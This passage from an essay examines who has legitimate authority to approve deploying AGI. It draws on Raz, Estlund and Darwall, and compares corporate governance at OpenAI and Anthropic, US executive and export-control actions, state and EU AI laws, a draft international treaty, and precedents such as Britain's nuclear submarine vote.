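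Raz's account better supports giving a regulator authority over the companies. Each developer already has good reason not to deploy a dangerous system, but it also has customers waiting and is exposed to the unilateralist's curse. In the earlier example of five developers, a single regulator would cut the chance of a mistaken deployment from 41% to 10%, even if it judged no better than they did.

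Raz later added that authority is justified only where deciding correctly matters more than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker might choose better husbands than most women do, but hardly anyone thinks this gives her the right to choose for them. People may likewise want to decide for themselves whether to hand most intellectual work to machines, even if they decide badly.

Supporters of democracy have a more basic objection, which is that being right does not entitle anyone to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the American philosopher David Estlund asks experts who would rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Another American philosopher, Stephen Darwall, made a similar point about financial advice. A man may have excellent reasons to follow an expert's advice about his pension, but she cannot order him to follow it, and he does not wrong her if he ignores it.

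A defender of Raz can reply that a pension concerns only one man, whereas people who share a problem often need a single answer to it. That is true of AGI, but a parliament, a regulator or a company could each supply a single answer, and the fact that one of them knows more does not show that the others must defer to it. Competence is a good reason to appoint someone, but the people affected must still make the appointment.

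### When nobody could revoke the decision

An irreversible deployment most obviously threatens the power to revoke, but people can dismiss a delegate even when they can't undo what the delegate did. Voters can remove a government that flooded a valley to make a reservoir, although the valley stays flooded. If AGI permanently eliminated the bookkeeper's profession, she could still help vote out the ministers who allowed it.

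If AGI killed everyone or took control of the world from humans, nobody could dismiss the people responsible or hold them accountable through a court or parliament. Authorisation, scope and competence would still hold in a sense, because people can establish them beforehand. For example, if a brother had permission to gamble with the savings, losing them would not change that.

Meeting three of the five conditions should not count as enough. People can be fairly careless about whom they appoint when they can correct the appointment later. If they may never get that chance, they have reason to insist on much clearer authorisation and a much narrower scope than they would for a reservoir.

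They could also revoke approval earlier. A regulator might approve a system and then wait six months, during which a legislature could cancel the approval. Each more capable system would need a new approval. The man dying of motor neurone disease could fairly complain about such delays, but the delays would let people withdraw their authority while doing so still had an effect.

AGI could also weaken accountability gradually. Ministries that found its advice reliable might let it make more and more of their decisions, until voters who had elected a minister were instead governed by a system that they had never appointed and that nobody fully understood.

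### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation

AI companies make most deployment decisions themselves. In 2016 Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI planned to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a governance board. If he weren't involved in the company, he said, he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" That question still needs an answer. Truthdig, which quotes the remark, accuses him of lying because OpenAI never set up the board, but he may have meant the plan and later abandoned it.

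According to the same essay, OpenAI's directors are Altman, several people who have run or helped run large organisations such as Facebook and Sony, an infrastructure investor, a retired American general and a computer scientist. The public elected none of them, though they may well be capable.

Under the structure that OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a non-profit foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the company that sells ChatGPT, and the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. This arrangement has some public accountability, because the elected attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated safeguards of this kind before they allowed the restructuring. However, people who live outside those states cannot vote for either official, even though the company's models may affect them.

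Events at OpenAI also show how hard it can be to use a legal power of removal. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

Anthropic divides control differently. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. The seven co-founders hold, through a separate company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), which describes Anthropic's October filing to go public. The founders lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for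 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

The rule against holding stock makes the trustees more like Raz's arbitrator, because they have less to gain from a risky release. But the public did not choose them and cannot dismiss them. Even people who buy Anthropic's shares will have almost no control over the company, although they can at least sell their shares.

Even if the trustees look after the bookkeeper's interests conscientiously, that does not mean she has authorised them to decide for her. A defender of the trust might compare them to a trustee who manages an orphan's inheritance, since he too acts for someone who never appointed him, and people accept his authority. But a court supervises him and can replace him, and he decides for the orphan only because she is a child, whereas the bookkeeper is an adult.

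### A voluntary order and a letter from the Commerce Department

Governments have a better claim to decide than companies do, so it matters whether they have decided anything. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order about the most advanced models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

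All of this is voluntary, and one clause rules out reading the section as authority for compulsory licensing. Under another, the order gives nobody a right they could enforce against the government in court. On paper, then, the order does not empower officials to refuse a deployment or citizens to demand a refusal.

A commentary in Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing by order anyway, unless an existing statute allowed it or Congress passed a new one. But ten days later the Commerce Department used another power, export control law, against Anthropic. Rozenshtein (2026) reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department sent the company a letter telling it to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees, from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

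Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone until 1 July. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. According to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), he objected that no coherent legal framework governs when the government may use this power.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a wider launch. Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing without a statute. The administration reportedly finished its framework for developers in early August but did not publish it. Conner was still asking in October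 which models the framework covers and who is allowed to see it, in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), written for the legal site Lawfare.

The United States government can stop a deployment, and has done so. Its voters authorised this in the ordinary way, by electing a president and the legislators who passed the export control law. But nobody outside the government can tell how far this power extends, and officials are hard to hold to account for breaking rules they keep secret. Conner gives the example of an administration that secretly gives its own party's campaign a new model before an election and withholds it from the other side.

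He does not object to the power itself and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the existing system arbitrary and reports that Anthropic has itself argued that government should be able to block unsafe deployments. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reported that two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for compulsory testing by a qualified third party.

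The Commerce Department's letter was also an odd way to protect the rest of the world. It treated the bookkeeper as someone to keep away from the models, while Americans could have kept using them if Anthropic had been able to tell which users were American. Export controls protect the country that imposes them, and officials who use them have no duty to consider how a deployment would affect people in Lisbon.

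### What the new AI laws let anyone refuse

The legislatures of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about advanced AI. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes these laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains the Illinois audits.

| Law | Main duties of large developers | Who can refuse a deployment |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days | Nobody |
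| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Nobody |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Nobody |
| The European Union's AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

New York nearly went further. The version its legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

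Disclosure still helps, because voters cannot hold a company or a minister to account for an incident they never hear about. California can also fine a developer for breaking its own published framework, including any promise not to release a model above some level of risk, although the developer writes the framework and can make that promise weaker.

These laws do not give companies permission to deploy AGI. The legislators who voted for SB 53 voted to make companies publish documents and report accidents. A company that obeys the law may be legally free to deploy AGI because no law forbids it, but this does not mean that the decision was delegated to it.

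The AI Act comes closest to giving the bookkeeper a say. She votes for the European Parliament, which helped write the Act, and for the national parliament that her government answers to. If the Commission finds that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk across the Union, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or take it off the market, and can fine a developer that refuses.

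But developers do not need permission to release such models, so the Commission might not act until the harm has begun. It also has no power outside the Union, so withdrawing an AGI system from Europe would not protect the bookkeeper from firms and criminals that used it elsewhere.

### A council of two countries

An international body could cover the people whom national laws leave out. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to create one. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence.

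The draft uses the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model as a rough measure of danger. It would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, an American and a Chinese inspector would have to be present and approve in writing before training began. None of the laws in the table requires that kind of advance permission.

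An executive council would govern the treaty, with only the United States and China as members at first. It would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of the technical staff. Other countries could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore them and adopt its own. A country that left the treaty would have to give up its large clusters of AI chips. Members could use sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force to stop anyone, including countries that had never joined, from developing superintelligence.

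The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people, and China's leaders do not face contested elections. Portugal could sign the treaty and attend a review conference every three years, but it would have no vote. Scher and colleagues defend the small council because these two countries lead in AI and a council with few members can change the rules quickly. They accept that parts of the plan could help authoritarian governments, but point out that if companies carry on as they are, perhaps one to ten people would control a superintelligence.

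The council in the draft is easier to justify than a similar council with the power to deploy AGI. Its main purpose is to prevent a risk to everyone, and if it was too cautious, a later council could relax the limits. The people the council might bomb and the dying man would have serious complaints, but most of humanity would only have to wait.

The weakness in authorisation becomes much more serious when the council decides to end the ban, because under the draft treaty two governments could end it for everyone. Scher and colleagues present their treaty as a way of carrying out the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which demanded strong public buy-in. Yet their suggested conditions for ending the ban concern the state of safety research, controls on misuse and a carefully monitored development project, and do not mention public approval.

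The treaty might also come too late for AGI. Its limits apply mostly to training, and Scher and colleagues warn that once a dangerous model exists, governments would need more invasive controls on its use. If Brockman is right that OpenAI has already built AGI, the draft's training limits would not stop the company from deploying it.

The British government has proposed something much looser. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve good purposes.

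Burnham said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future, but the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, whose governments are not freely elected. The announcement does not explain how the governments would reach a decision, or who would step in when an AI system went wrong. A compact could settle both questions, but so far the proposal gives nobody the power to refuse a deployment.

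### The risks that governments already accept

The best defence of delegation is that elected governments already accept enormous risks on their citizens' behalf. In July 2016 British MPs voted by 472 to 117 to replace the submarines that carry the country's nuclear missiles. These weapons might deter an attack or help to cause a catastrophe, and nobody can give reliable odds for either. The government did not ask each citizen to consent, and most people who oppose the missiles still accept that Parliament had the right to decide.

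Parliament's vote on the submarines shows that representatives can sometimes settle a question of life and death that their voters do not fully understand. Anyone who says that nobody could ever authorise a dangerous and uncertain policy has to explain why that vote was invalid. But the MPs debated a specific proposal and voted on the record, and a later Parliament can scrap the submarines. No legislature has held a similar vote on deploying AGI. The example therefore shows what a government might do, but it does not support a company deploying AGI on its own.

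Consent through elected representatives also leaves out foreigners. In October 1962 President Kennedy blockaded Cuba to force the Soviet Union to remove its missiles, and he later told an adviser that the chance of war had been between one in three and one in two. Such a war would have killed people in dozens of countries who had no vote in American elections. Kennedy could say that he was responding to an existing danger and had only days to act, whereas a government that approved AGI would be adding a danger and could choose when to do so.

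Governments often expose foreigners to risk, as when they license a coal-fired power station, but many also accept that they owe those foreigners something. Under the 1991 Espoo Convention, a country that plans a project likely to cause serious environmental harm across a border must notify its neighbours, consult them and let their public comment, though the neighbours get no veto. In 2016 the convention's compliance committee found that Britain had broken these rules over a new nuclear power station at Hinkley Point.

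A similar duty for AGI would let the Portuguese government speak for the bookkeeper, and a treaty ratified by most countries would come closer to authorisation from her. Such a treaty would do less for people under dictatorships, whose rulers can sign it without popular support.

Even a properly authorised regulator has to find out what it is approving, and the developer holds much of that information. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. In 2021, after two crashes had killed 346 people, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the regulator about software that could push the aircraft's nose down.

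AI regulators similarly depend on developers for information. European officials heard about the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI reported it to them, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. OpenAI deserves some credit for that, but regulators cannot count on every developer to do the same. Independent auditors, government testers, and inspectors with access to the training code can reduce this dependence.

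Representatives, regulators and companies cannot discover what nobody knows. The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) that AISI told Burnham current safety methods have "significant limitations", and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. A regulator could refuse approval until the developer produced better evidence, as drug regulators do, but a legislature would first have to make the regulator's approval compulsory.
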